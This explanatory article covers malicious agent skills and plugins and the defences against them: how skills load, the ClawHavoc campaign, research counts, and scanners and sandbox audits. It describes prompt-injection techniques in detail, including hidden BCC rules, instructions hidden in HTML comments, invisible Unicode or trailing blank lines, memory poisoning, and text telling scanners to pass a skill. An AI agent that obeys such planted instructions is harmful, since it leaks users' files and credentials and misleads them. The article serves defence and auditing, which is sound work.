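# Malicious agent skills and plugins, and auditing tool calls after they run

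## What agent skills and plugins are, and what an installed one can do

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model's output can trigger actions such as reading files, running commands, browsing the web and sending email. Skills and plugins are add-ons for agents. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with a few scripts, for one kind of task. A plugin is a larger bundle that a user installs in one step. Both are recent; *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dates the first skills to October 2025, in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The coding agents Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also support skills. Most available skills come from strangers, and an installed skill can usually do anything on the computer that its user can.

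### The path of one tool call

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The model produces only text and cannot open files or run programs, so it outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run the test suite with the exact command as an argument. The software around the model, called the harness, checks the call against the permission settings, runs the command in the user's terminal and adds the output to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next step. With the error message in context, the model makes further tool calls to search for the relevant source files, read them, edit the code and run the tests again. When the tests pass, it stops making tool calls and writes its answer.

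The model generates tool calls, and the harness runs them. Any text in the model's context can influence the next call, including the user's messages, test output and instructions a stranger wrote into a skill. Because every call passes through the harness, a defender can block or log calls in one place. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. In Manual mode, it prompts the user before file edits and shell commands. In Auto mode, the usual starting mode in recent versions, a second model reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky.

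### What a skill contains and when the model reads it

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. It opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in Markdown, and the format doesn't restrict them. The skill's folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

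An agent loads a skill in stages to save context. At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, which takes up roughly 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a skill looks relevant to the task, the model requests the full SKILL.md. It opens the remaining files only when the task requires them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF forms. The model reads SKILL.md with a shell command, then follows a reference in it to a second file about filling in forms. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form fields, and the model can run this script without loading its code into context.

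The model may have seen nothing of a skill's script except its file name and some prose recommending it, so nobody should count on the model to notice if the code does something other than what the prose says. The skill's description, however, is in the context of every session, even if the user never uses the skill again.

### Skills, plugins, hooks and MCP servers

Anthropic's *Glossary* defines a plugin as a single installable unit that bundles skills, hooks, subagents (helper agents with their own context) and MCP servers. These parts differ mainly in what triggers their code.

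A skill's script runs when the model requests it, while a hook runs automatically when the harness reaches a fixed point, such as the start of a session or the moment before a tool call. Anthropic warns that command hooks run with the user's full permissions and can change or delete any file the user's account can access. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents over the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Some of these servers run remotely, and others are processes that the harness starts on the user's machine. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, the servers inside a plugin start automatically once the user enables the plugin. Plugins can also include monitors, which are shell commands that run for the whole session.

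| Component | What starts its code | Where the code runs | With whose rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill script | A tool call from the model | The user's machine | The user's |
| Command hook | The harness, at a fixed event | The user's machine | The user's |
| Monitor | The harness, while the plugin is active | The user's machine | The user's |
| Local MCP server | The harness | The user's machine, as a separate process | The user's |
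| Remote MCP server | Its operator | The operator's machine | The operator's, plus any account access the user grants |

The table describes an agent on somebody's own computer. MCP servers that run locally inherit full local privileges, as Pluto Security, a company that sells security products, points out. The table therefore differs from the account by Liu and colleagues, who say that skills run locally while MCP servers run on separately administered machines, which is true only of remote servers.

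For anyone vetting a plugin, SKILL.md may be the smallest risk, because a hostile hook can do harm without influencing the model. For security reasons, Anthropic prevents a plugin's subagents from declaring their own hooks or MCP servers, but the plugin can still include both at its top level.

### Why the author needs no break-in

An operating system gives a program the rights of the account that started it, regardless of who wrote the program. Claude Code and the scripts it launches therefore run with the user's rights. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model fills in the command documented in SKILL.md and the harness runs it on the user's machine with the user's privileges. The command can read any saved passwords, access keys and client files that the user can open. An ordinary intruder has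 to find and exploit a flaw to get this access. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker using a skill can skip that stage because the user has already granted the privileges.

Permission prompts only partly limit what an installed skill or plugin can do. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before its file tools act outside the project folder, but Anthropic acknowledges that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can. Approving a script by name means approving everything inside it. The software company Red Hat (2026) describes the same problem for plugins, where a skill invokes a command, the command calls a script, and the script reaches an MCP server. The user approved the install but none of these steps separately.

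Red Hat also claims that nothing in a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can access). This is about right for the default setup on a personal machine, but too broad as a general claim. Users can turn on a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses shell commands can reach, and Anthropic's hosted cloud sessions each run in an isolated virtual machine with limited network access. The optional sandbox covers the agent's shell commands but not a plugin's monitors.

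### What carries over from npm and browser extensions

These risks predate agents. A package from npm, the registry that JavaScript developers use, also runs with the rights of whoever starts it. Skills and plugins inherited open publishing from such registries, along with users' habit of trusting whatever looks popular or familiar. Skills.sh, a directory run by the web-hosting company Vercel, ranks skills by how often people install them. Familiar names are easy to imitate. Liu and colleagues attribute 54.1% of the malicious skills they confirmed to a single actor who used a template to impersonate known brands.

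Browser extensions have a similar history of covert data theft, but a browser limits an extension to the permissions it declares. A skill can list tools in an optional field called allowed-tools, but this pre-approves those tools to run rather than limiting the skill to them. Support for the field varies between agents.

Skills create a new risk because an agent can act on their documentation directly. A dangerous command in an npm package's documentation hurts only a developer who copies it into a terminal. A skill's documentation is an input to the agent on every use, and the model may issue the command itself as a tool call. Li and colleagues found between 6.6 and 22.8 times as many risky install instructions in SKILL.md files as in the installer scripts beside them, which the harness doesn't run automatically. A check of only the installers would therefore miss most of these instructions.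 In the same collection, 55.7% of the skills contained no executable code, so a conventional code scan would have nothing to examine in them.

An agent assembles its calls on the spot from the user's request and whatever web page or email it has just read, whereas a developer writes and reviews the calls in a package. Li and colleagues tested how this affects skills by well-meaning authors. They planted attack text in outside content, then ran a live agent with 200 skills that their static analysis had flagged as risky. The agent executed the planted payload for 48.5% of the skills, nearly always in its own shell before the skill had started. The payload reached a flaw in the skill itself for only 5.0%. Because the sample came from flagged skills, these rates don't describe skills at large, but they show that outside text can cause an agent to run commands with the user's full rights even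 when the skill's author meant no harm.

### The registries and who may publish

The number of skills grew quickly from the start. In January 2026, about three months after skills launched, Liu and colleagues collected 73,193 of them from skillsmp.com and 25,187 from a smaller site, skills.rest. The often-quoted total of more than 98,000 adds the two counts and may include some skills twice, since both sites crawl public GitHub repositories. The sites list whatever skills they find there, and neither vets them centrally.

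ClawHub is the skill registry of the open-source agent OpenClaw and was the target of the ClawHavoc campaign of malicious uploads. It held 48,682 skills, including near-identical copies, from 17,130 authors when Li and colleagues copied it in March 2026. They call it the largest public skill registry, presumably because it hosts skills, whereas skillsmp.com indexes other people's repositories. Authors publish on ClawHub without the lock files (exact lists of dependency versions) and automated checks that help mature package registries keep out versions with known vulnerabilities. Of the skills whose dependencies the researchers could resolve, 49.6% relied on a version with a publicly known vulnerability, and in 78.3% of those cases the vulnerability was already public when the author released the skill. With npm packages, the vulnerability usually becomes public after the release. These sites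 grew so quickly that counts from January and March are a poor guide to their size in October.

The vendors' own catalogues are far smaller and somewhat stricter. Anthropic's official plugin marketplace held roughly a hundred plugins in May 2026, and authors apply to it through a submission form. Anthropic also has a separate community marketplace, which users have to add themselves and where submissions go through automated safety screening. A listing does not guarantee that a plugin is safe. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* said that the company does not control the servers, files and other software inside plugins, and Anthropic still does not security-audit any MCP server. Publishers also don't need either catalogue. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* explains that anyone can host a marketplace with a git repository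 and a correctly formatted catalogue file, and that users can add it with one command.

### Three moments at which a defender can act

Before installation, a skill is a folder of files that a person or a scanner can inspect. Anthropic recommends thoroughly auditing any skill from a less-trusted source, especially its code dependencies, bundled files and instructions to contact outside networks. For plugins, Claude Code can list the hooks, skills and servers that an install would add. Anthropic notes that a plugin from a local or custom marketplace may instead show only a notice that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. Users can therefore have less information about plugins from unfamiliar publishers.

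Before a tool call runs, the harness has the exact command and can still refuse it. In Claude Code, this step triggers the PreToolUse event, and a defender can attach a hook to it that denies, for example, any command that deletes a directory tree. The hook receives the command line, which doesn't show what a script launched by that command will do. A plugin's own hooks and monitors are harder to catch at this point because the harness starts them without any tool call from the model. Whoever installs the plugin decides whether to allow them, unless an administrator has turned off plugin hooks altogether.

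After a tool call runs, the harness has the result, and a PostToolUse event fires if the call succeeded. A review can then use evidence that did not exist before the call, such as what the command returned and which calls followed it. The review cannot prevent the call, and it can reverse only some of the effects. Claude Code can restore files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but it cannot undo changes made through the shell or to remote databases. If the call sent a password to someone else, that person can use it until the owner changes it.

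## How a malicious skill does its harm

A malicious skill can contain a harmful program or consist only of text. A text-only skill works only if the agent follows a hostile instruction or the user installs a "required" program that is actually malware. Plugins can also do harm through hooks and MCP servers. The most detailed collection of real cases comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran suspicious skills to see what they did.

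### How researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills

Liu and colleagues searched the scripts and SKILL.md files in the 98,380 listings they had collected in January 2026. They looked for 14 warning patterns, such as code that reads stored passwords or a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. Fixed patterns miss freely worded instructions, so the researchers also used a language model, GPT-5.2, to look for manipulative text in SKILL.md. The search produced 4,287 candidates.

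They then ran every candidate in a container (an isolated environment) with fake access keys planted as bait. They triggered each skill several times with different inputs, logged its network traffic and file access, and stopped it after 60 seconds. Of the candidates, 762 showed at least one suspicious sign, such as sending the fake keys to an outside server. Two researchers independently reviewed these and confirmed the 157 that both rated at least probably malicious. The registries' maintainers later removed all 157. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools whose normal work resembles an attack, such as password managers and penetration-testing utilities.

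The 157 confirmed skills make up 0.16% of the listings. The true share of malicious skills is at least that high, but it's hard to know how much higher. The researchers re-examined a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second test. A trigger might be a certain date or the fact that the skill is running on a company's production server. One confirmed skill, Stealth Ops, downloads its second program only when it is running outside working hours on a production machine with administrator rights.

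The paper's appendix calls this whole dormant group malware. If that is right, the candidates included about 4,000 malicious skills, and the initial pattern search was correct about 95% of the time. But the paper also argues that pattern matching cannot reliably tell malice from ordinary configuration, and nobody saw these triggers fire. The true number among the candidates could be anywhere from 157 to about 4,000. The researchers tested only a small sample of the 94,093 skills that had matched no pattern.

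### Code that comes with the skill

One of the confirmed malicious skills, math-calculator, was supposedly for arithmetic. Its Python script also contained a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. When a user who has installed the skill asks for a calculation, the agent runs the script and the connection opens. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop this.

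An attacker can add malicious instructions to a useful skill that someone else wrote. One attacker copied a legitimate skill for PowerPoint files and added three lines to its 484-line instruction file. The new lines instructed the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A reviewer would find the change at once by comparing the copy with the original, but in the copy alone it looks like a routine backup step.

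The Hacker News describes similar cases from Koi Security's audit of ClawHub. Two skills for the betting site Polymarket hid reverse shells inside working code, and a third sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

Liu and colleagues labelled 632 separate flaws in their 157 skills and found 532 of them (84.2%) in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in executable files. The four instruction-level patterns, which manipulate the agent, account for only 209 flaws in total, so at least 323 of the flaws in SKILL.md must be of other kinds. Some deliver ordinary malware through the text, such as a documented command that fetches a program and runs it.

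### Instructions to the agent

Another confirmed malicious skill, Email Skill, needed no malware. Its SKILL.md contained instructions to add an outside address to the BCC field of any email with several recipients, without asking the user's permission or mentioning the extra address. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a contract to two colleagues. The model loads the skill, follows its instructions and makes an ordinary send-email call with three addresses instead of two. The harness sends the email, and the attacker gets a copy of the contract. Because the user asked for an email, the call looks normal unless someone checks the recipients.

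This works because a skill is supposed to instruct the agent, and the model cannot reliably tell a helpful rule from a hostile one. Attackers improve their chances with forceful wording. AI Truthfulness Enforcer was presented as a safety tool, with a "mandatory activation protocol" and rules declared impossible to bypass. Another skill, Slack Bridge, banned the tool that Claude Code uses to ask the user a question, which removed one chance for a person to notice a problem.

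Liu and colleagues sort most of their cases into two types. "Data thieves" (110 cases, or 70.1%) run scripts from a remote server but don't try to override the agent's instructions. "Agent hijackers" (16 cases, or 10.2%) try to override the instructions but don't run remote scripts. Eight skills do both, far fewer than expected if the two methods were unrelated. A monitor that watches for suspicious programs would catch many of the data thieves but could miss the hijackers, while a tool that only analyses wording could miss the data thieves.

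The real split is probably less lopsided than it looks from these numbers, because the publisher who impersonated brands with a template produced 85 of the 157 skills. The copies share 26 identical lines, including a promise that credentials never leave the machine, alongside a command that runs a script from the attacker's server. Without this publisher, 72 skills remain, of which about 25 to 35 are data thieves and about 15 are hijackers, a ratio of roughly two to one rather than seven to one. The paper's significance tests are also weaker than they look, because copies of a template are not independent observations.

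### False prerequisites: the ClawHavoc campaign

In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers used skills mainly as a pretext for installing something else. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from this campaign. VirusTotal, a Google-owned malware-scanning service that sells security products, gives a first-hand account of skills with the same lures in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). It traced 314 malicious skills to a single ClawHub account.

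ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old upload skills. The attackers named theirs after things people were likely to search for, such as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube summarizers and Google Workspace tools, and also used misspellings of "ClawHub". A user who installed one found professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program as required.

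On Windows, the instructions in the documentation were to download a password-protected archive from GitHub and run the program inside. The program was a trojan that, according to Koi, recorded keystrokes to capture passwords and access keys. On a Mac, the instructions were to copy a script from a text-sharing site into the terminal. The script, which was encoded to obscure its purpose, fetched more files from the attackers' server, the last of which was a version of Atomic Stealer. Criminals can rent this program for $500 to $1,000 a month, and it collects saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

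VirusTotal examined one of these skills, called Yahoo Finance, and found almost no code in it. No antivirus engine flagged the skill's own files, because the malware was not in them. Sixteen engines did recognize the Mac program at the end of the chain.

Accounts differ on who carried out the instructions. Koi and VirusTotal describe users following the steps, while The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes skills that instructed the agent to download and run the files. The same text could lead to either, since an agent with shell access can also follow an installation guide. The harness has a record of the command if the agent runs it, but the agent's log may not include a command that the user pastes into a separate terminal.

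ClawHub responded by letting users report skills and by automatically scanning every upload. But in June 2026, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another batch of malicious skills, including two programs for stealing data from Macs.

### MCP servers and hooks

An MCP server supplies a name and description for each of its tools, and the harness gives these to the model so the model can choose between tools. A hostile server operator can put instructions into a tool description, much as a skill's author can put them into SKILL.md. These instructions can influence the model even if it never calls the tool. If it does call the tool, the server also receives the call's arguments, which for an email tool include the full text of the message and all its recipients.

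Liu and colleagues did not collect MCP servers, so their study can't show how common hostile tool descriptions are. They did find a skill, Lark Agent, that misused an MCP connection in another way. Its configuration file connected the agent to the attacker's workspace, using credentials the attacker had already filled in. Anything the agent saved through that connection would end up in the attacker's account, while the tool would appear to the user to work.

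Hooks give an attacker wider access because they run at fixed points, whatever the model does. The Hooks Automation skill used one hook before each tool call to monitor the agent and another after each call to send the results to an outside server. A third hook copied out the agent's memory at the end of the session. A defender would use these same events to block and log tool calls. Two other skills stayed inactive until a hook injected a particular codeword.

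An attacker can also replace the model. Plan Refine changed the address where Claude Code sent its requests, so that every prompt, piece of code and document passed through the attacker's server, where a different model answered. It also switched off the permission checks. The agent's log would still list every tool call, but the attacker's model would have produced them.

### Example code that ends up in the user's work

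Skills for programmers often include sample code for the agent to adapt. If a sample contains a hostile web address or names a malicious package, the agent may copy it into the user's project. The harm then starts only when somebody runs the finished project, perhaps on a colleague's computer or a company server. Deleting the skill at that point doesn't help because the copied code remains in the project.

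It's unclear how often this happens. None of the 14 patterns Liu and colleagues searched for covers it specifically. A short sandbox run wouldn't reveal it either, because the dangerous code doesn't exist as a program until the agent writes it. Searching the samples directly produces many false alarms. A scanner the researchers examined flagged ordinary sample requests and made-up keys in test files.

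### Harm without malware

Later data suggest that text-only attacks are common. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service. VirusTotal's own system classified 6,637 of them (about 18%) as malicious, and 62% of these contained no malicious code. Submitted files are not a random sample of what people install, which is one reason the malicious share is much higher here than in the security company ESET's count. ESET classified only about 0.3% of nearly 900,000 skills as malicious, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026).

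Some of these attacks don't steal anything. One skill retrieves health statistics from the World Health Organization, but its last line instructs the agent to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero, whatever the real figure is. The agent makes a legitimate request and gets the correct data, then gives the user a false answer. Someone reading a log of the tool calls would see nothing wrong unless they compared the returned data with the answer.

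Fourteen other skills contained usable documentation followed by a hidden line for registering the agent with an outside hub. The hub's operator would then know the agent exists and could receive regular signals from it. VirusTotal classifies the sample it describes as a backdoor, although the hidden line contains only web addresses.

A skill's author could use the same approach to take money. If a user has given an agent access to a shop account or a cryptocurrency wallet, the author could add a rule to prefer a certain seller or to send payments to a certain account. The agent would pay with the user's login, so the payment service would receive a valid request from an authorized customer, and antivirus software would have no malicious file to detect. ESET found skills for online purchasing in its collection, but a purchasing skill is not malicious in itself. Help Net Security reports no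 thefts by this method, so for now the risk is plausible but unmeasured.

### Hiding the attack from users and reviewers

An attacker may want to hide an attack from the user, who sees mainly what the agent reports, or from a reviewer, who reads the skill's files. Hiding it from the user often takes only a one-sentence instruction, as in Email Skill. VirusTotal gives no count of such instructions because words like "silently" also appear in legitimate skills, and simple rules could not separate the malicious uses from the legitimate ones.

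VirusTotal found text hidden from reviewers in only 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills, or 1.4%. It counted a skill only if the harmful instruction itself was hidden, so the real number may be higher. In most of the rest, a person who opened the files could see the harmful text or code, though the skill's author might have made it look routine.

The most common technique, used in 56 skills, was to put the instruction after a long run of blank lines. One skill for writing sales emails seemed to end normally, but 672 lines further down it had an instruction to send a copy of every email, with the user's research spreadsheet attached, to an outside address. A reviewer may stop scrolling before that point, and a scanner that cuts off long files may never process the instruction.

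In 28 skills, the author put instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub and most skill marketplaces leave out when they display a page. The agent reads the raw file, so it sees the comment too. In four skills called api-helper, the comment was a request to send all available access keys to a web address, supposedly for a standard security check. The 14 skills with the outside hub also used comments. These two groups make up 18 of the 28, so there are probably fewer separate attackers than skills.

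The remaining six used invisible Unicode characters. Some of these characters correspond to ordinary letters, so a skill author can write a sentence that most editors display as an empty line. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrates this by adding an invisible instruction to a real skill from OpenAI. It lists Gemini, Claude and Grok among the models known to follow such text. Other skill authors put invisible characters between visible words, so a search for a phrase like "API keys" no longer matches.

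Several of the six are demonstrations rather than working attacks. One was presented as a check for hidden characters in an agent's memory, but it contained 888 of them, which spelled out an instruction to save a rule to memory and add a line of text to every answer. A visible note in the same file claimed that the skill had passed an audit and told automated scanners to mark it as safe.

Liu and colleagues' figures on concealment look very different. They found undocumented behaviour in 115 of their 157 skills, or 73.2%. The two results are compatible because VirusTotal counted text that a reader could not easily see, while Liu and colleagues compared each skill's documentation with what the skill did when it ran. Nearly half of the undocumented behaviours were connections to network addresses missing from the documentation. A reviewer could see such an address in the script but might not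 realize that it didn't belong there.

The paper also reports that concealment rises with sophistication, from 0% of basic skills to 100% of advanced ones. This follows largely from the definitions, because the researchers counted a skill as basic only if it had no undocumented behaviour and as advanced only if it had some. The result is therefore weak evidence that more capable attackers hide their work better.

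An attacker can also avoid review by publishing a harmless skill and changing it later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign on skills.sh in which attackers cloned existing skills and later added code that steals credentials.

### Telling malice from carelessness

Many honest developers also write instructions that download a program and run it immediately, and these can look just like a ClawHavoc prerequisite. Whether they cause harm depends on what the server sends back, which the server's owner can change at any time.

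Liu and colleagues infer intent partly from how many flaws occur together. The malicious skills in their study have an average of 4.03 flaws each, and 80.3% have at least three. The large publisher's skills average about 4.4 flaws and the others about 3.6, so that publisher alone does not explain the pattern. A single flaw is weaker evidence, because a skill may need to read an access key to log in to a service, or send data to a server to work. A skill that does both is more suspicious, especially if its documentation mentions neither.

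Li and colleagues also looked for mistakes by developers who meant no harm in their 48,682 ClawHub skills. They manually reviewed 3,428 cases that their main detectors had flagged. In 315 skills, they confirmed that input from the agent could reach a function that runs commands or code. They tested 22 of these flaws in a sandbox and could exploit 21 from start to finish. Two reviewers agreed only moderately on which code flaws were real, so the count of 315 involves some judgement.

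Outdated dependencies are common on ClawHub but mattered much less, because the agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills. Someone who ranked skills by number of dependency warnings would spend most of their time on flaws an attacker can't reach through the agent.

To separate a faulty skill from a faulty agent, Li and colleagues define exploitation in terms of the command the agent builds. The agent turns outside content *c* into a command *A(c)*, and it can exploit a skill if running *A(c)* executes the attacker's code for some *c*. That code may run inside the skill, through a flaw the skill's author left there, or in the agent's shell before the skill starts, because a shell treats certain characters in a command as instructions.

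The researchers illustrate this with a travel skill that takes the name of a city. An attacker puts shell instructions on a web page where the destination's name should be. The agent copies that text into the skill's command, and the shell runs the attacker's part first, even if the skill itself has no flaws.

In Li and colleagues' live test, the agent nearly always ran the planted code in its own shell, so they recommend that agent software stop passing skill arguments through a shell. Removing the skill would not fix that weakness. The result also matters for incident investigations, because a harmful command can appear in the log right after a skill was loaded even if the skill's author had nothing to do with it.

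### Harmful instructions in the agent's memory

Some agents keep notes in files such as MEMORY.md, which are loaded into the model's context in later sessions. A skill that writes to these files can keep influencing the agent after the skill is removed. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) lists this kind of behavioural backdoor among five techniques found in skills. One skill in the October analysis promoted a website where agents post messages. It directed the agent to save a reminder that it had unread replies there. The reminder would remain after the skill was uninstalled and give the agent a reason to return to the site in later sessions.

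Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted in The Hacker News, warn that an attacker could also split an attack into pieces so that no single file or web page contains all of it. Each piece would look harmless when the agent saved it to memory, and the pieces would later combine into a full set of instructions.

An agent that writes skills from its own experience is a borderline case. If it learned from a manipulated web page or drew the wrong lesson from a task, it could save a harmful procedure and follow it later. There would be no malicious publisher to identify and no download to inspect. Registry checks would not help, because the skill would never have passed through a registry.

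## Checking a skill before installing it

Checking a skill before installation takes six steps: reading SKILL.md, comparing the skill's stated purpose with what its files touch, looking into the publisher and the repository, scanning the files, running the skill in a sandbox with fake credentials, and deciding whether to install it. The first three steps need little more than a copy of the folder and a text editor. Scanners and sandboxes can check far more skills, but their accuracy varies so much between tests that a verdict alone is not a good reason to install or reject a skill.

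### Reading SKILL.md as instructions to a program

A reader should treat SKILL.md as instructions to a program that has the reader's own permissions on the computer. For each instruction, the reader can ask what the agent would do and whether they would run the same command themselves. An instruction to install another program first, hide something from the user or save a rule to memory needs a very good reason. It's best to open the raw file and scroll to the end, because rendered web pages hide comments and some attackers put the harmful line far below the rest.

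Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, recommends reading every source file line by line. This is quick for many skills, since more than half of those on ClawHub contain no code. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and found scripts in only 11.8% to 15.7% of those outside ClawHub. Scripts take longer to check, and reading one without understanding the code doesn't count as checking it.

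### Comparing the purpose with what the skill touches

The next step is to list the files the skill reads or writes, the network addresses it contacts and the secrets it uses, such as passwords and access keys. Every entry should serve the skill's stated purpose. For example, a skill that publishes a website needs network access, but one that formats documents usually doesn't.

In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to a PowerPoint skill, apparently the altered copy described in the previous section. Many legitimate scripts also upload files, so neither SKILL.md nor the backup script is conclusive alone, and a reader has to check them together.

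Someone checking a skill sometimes has to follow the data through three files. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a troubleshooting skill that tells the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. A configuration file adds the user's saved cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each file on its own fits the skill's stated purpose.

Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, tested how much comparing a skill's behaviour with its purpose helps an automatic scanner. Their tool, SkillLite, first infers from SKILL.md which abilities the skill should need, and a small language model then judges the skill's behaviour against that list. SkillLite caught 96.1% of the malicious skills in one test set, and 29.2% without the inference step, because the model then had no standard for deciding which sensitive actions were out of place.

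### Looking into the publisher and the repository

Attackers often publish in bulk. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills on ClawHub, and two publishers accounted for 88% of them. Looking at a publisher's other skills can therefore be very informative, especially if they include dozens of near-identical ones under different names.

A marketplace listing is weak evidence of who wrote a skill. Skills.sh doesn't authenticate publishers, and it adds a skill to its directory when somebody installs it with the site's command-line tool. Popularity is also a weak sign that a skill is safe. Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners on Skills.sh had flagged 16.2% of the skills with more than 1,000 installs, compared with 19.3% of all skills. The repositories of flagged skills also looked much like a random set in age, activity and number of stars. But most of the flagged skills were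 probably harmless, so this comparison can't show whether real attackers' repositories look different.

The rest of the repository is more useful, because it can explain behaviour that looks alarming in isolation. A skill that tries out stolen passwords is suspicious by itself but makes sense inside a well-documented project for security testing. Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to compare each skill with the project's README and up to three other files, for about one cent per skill. An attacker can write a convincing repository or copy one, so a good match is only mildly reassuring. If the skill resembles a better-known one, comparing the two line by line is a stronger test.

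### How scanners judge the files

The simplest scanners search for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. They take less than a second per skill. They miss attacks that use different wording or an unusual code library, and they flag harmless skills that contain the same commands. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) compares several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Rules for YARA, a common tool for matching malware, flagged 73 of the malicious skills but also 49 of the harmless ones. Another tool, OSS-Detect-Backdoor, raised more alerts per harmless skill (11.7 on average) than per malicious skill (6.3), so a long list of alerts isn't a sign of malice.

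Program analysis follows data through the skill instead of looking for isolated phrases. Zhao and colleagues built SCS, a scanner that uses a language model to translate the instructions in SKILL.md into simple program statements. For example, an instruction to read a private key and upload it becomes one statement that reads the file and another that sends what the first returned. SCS combines these statements and the skill's scripts in a single graph. It labels each piece of data by how far to trust its origin, how sensitive it is and what actions it enables. It then applies fixed rules to find dangerous paths, such as one from a private file to an outside address.

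The translation into statements was correct for 92.5% to 94.5% of 400 instructions from real skills, depending on the language model. SCS can still miss a secret in a file with an uninformative name, or an address that the program computes only while running. Wang and colleagues' scanner, MalSkills, builds a similar graph but uses a language model to make the final judgement. The attacks it missed included documentation that directs users to an outside download, which was also the main trick in the ClawHavoc campaign.

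A language model can also read the skill and judge it directly. This works better on reworded instructions, but text inside the skill can mislead the model, and many models flag almost anything that looks risky. In *Runtime Skill Audit*, Lan and Xiao (2026) tested two versions of a scanner for OpenClaw skills. The standard version caught 70% of the malicious skills and flagged 12% of the harmless ones. The version with a language model as judge caught 98% of the malicious skills but flagged 90% of the harmless ones, which is hardly better than rejecting everything.

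MalSkills' accuracy also depends on the model it uses. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, it caught 70% of the malicious skills and flagged 14% of the harmless ones with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 95% and 24% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

SkillLite uses the model for a narrower task. Fixed rules first collect suspicious passages from all the skill's files, including some encoded text. The model then receives these passages with their surrounding lines and the skill's purpose, and judges whether the purpose requires them. A check took 19 to 29 seconds with a model small enough to run on a company's own hardware, so the company doesn't have to send private skills to an outside service.

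All these methods share the weakness of judging a skill by its files. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) used a research tool called SkillCloak to disguise known malicious skills without changing what they did. The more effective disguise got past every tested scanner at least 90% of the time.

### Running the skill with decoy credentials

Running a skill in a sandbox shows what it does, whatever its files look like. A user can repeat Liu and colleagues' bait-key test on a small scale, using a disposable machine with no real accounts or private files. The agent should carry out a few tasks the skill is meant to help with. If a bait key appears in the outgoing traffic, the skill or the agent has sent something it had no need to send.

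Lan and Xiao automate this in Runtime Skill Audit. A language model lists the tools the skill is likely to use and the sensitive things it could reach, then writes tasks that target them. The system prepares matching files, fake credentials and saved memory, and runs an OpenClaw agent with only that skill enabled. For services the sandbox lacks, such as Gmail, it supplies a fake command that records what the skill tries to do. If the run fails before reaching the relevant part, another model tries to fix it, so that a crash doesn't count as good behaviour. Finally, a model judges the skill from the record of the run.

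One skill tested in Runtime Skill Audit was supposed to summarize report notes. The agent opened the skill's helper script and found code that would send the agent's login file to a remote server when certain words appeared in the notes. The agent refused to run the script, so nothing left the machine. Runtime Skill Audit still classified the skill as harmful, because a different agent, or the same one on another day, might have run the script.

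SkillDetonate, the detector in *Cloak and Detonate*, relies on the operating system's record rather than a model's judgement. When the agent or the skill tries to read a sensitive file, SkillDetonate replaces the secret with a unique marker. It then tracks the marker through other files, programs and the agent's own text, even if a program encrypts it. SkillDetonate raises an alarm if the marked data goes to an address that isn't on an approved list, or if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or installs a program from an untrusted source. If a skill writes new instructions for the agent while it runs, SkillDetonate has the agent carry those out too.

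SkillDetonate missed attacks mainly because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it, leaving no harmful action to detect. Runtime Skill Audit, by contrast, can count a refusal as evidence. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* points out that an attacker could cause such misses deliberately, with text that steers the agent away from the harmful step during a test. A sandbox run can also miss a dormant trigger, and a Linux sandbox won't show what a Mac program does. Tracking secrets won't reveal a skill that makes the agent give false answers, since no secret goes anywhere. Reading SKILL.md is a better check for that kind of attack.

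### How accurate the tools are

The table shows the main results for the newer tools. The two false-positive rates from Zhao and colleagues' test are calculated from the accuracy and detection rates they report.

| Tool | Method | Test set | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime Skill Audit | Sandbox run | 50 malicious, 50 harmless | 88% | 8% |
| SkillDetonate | Sandbox run | Synthetic: 450 malicious, 150 harmless | 97% | 2% |
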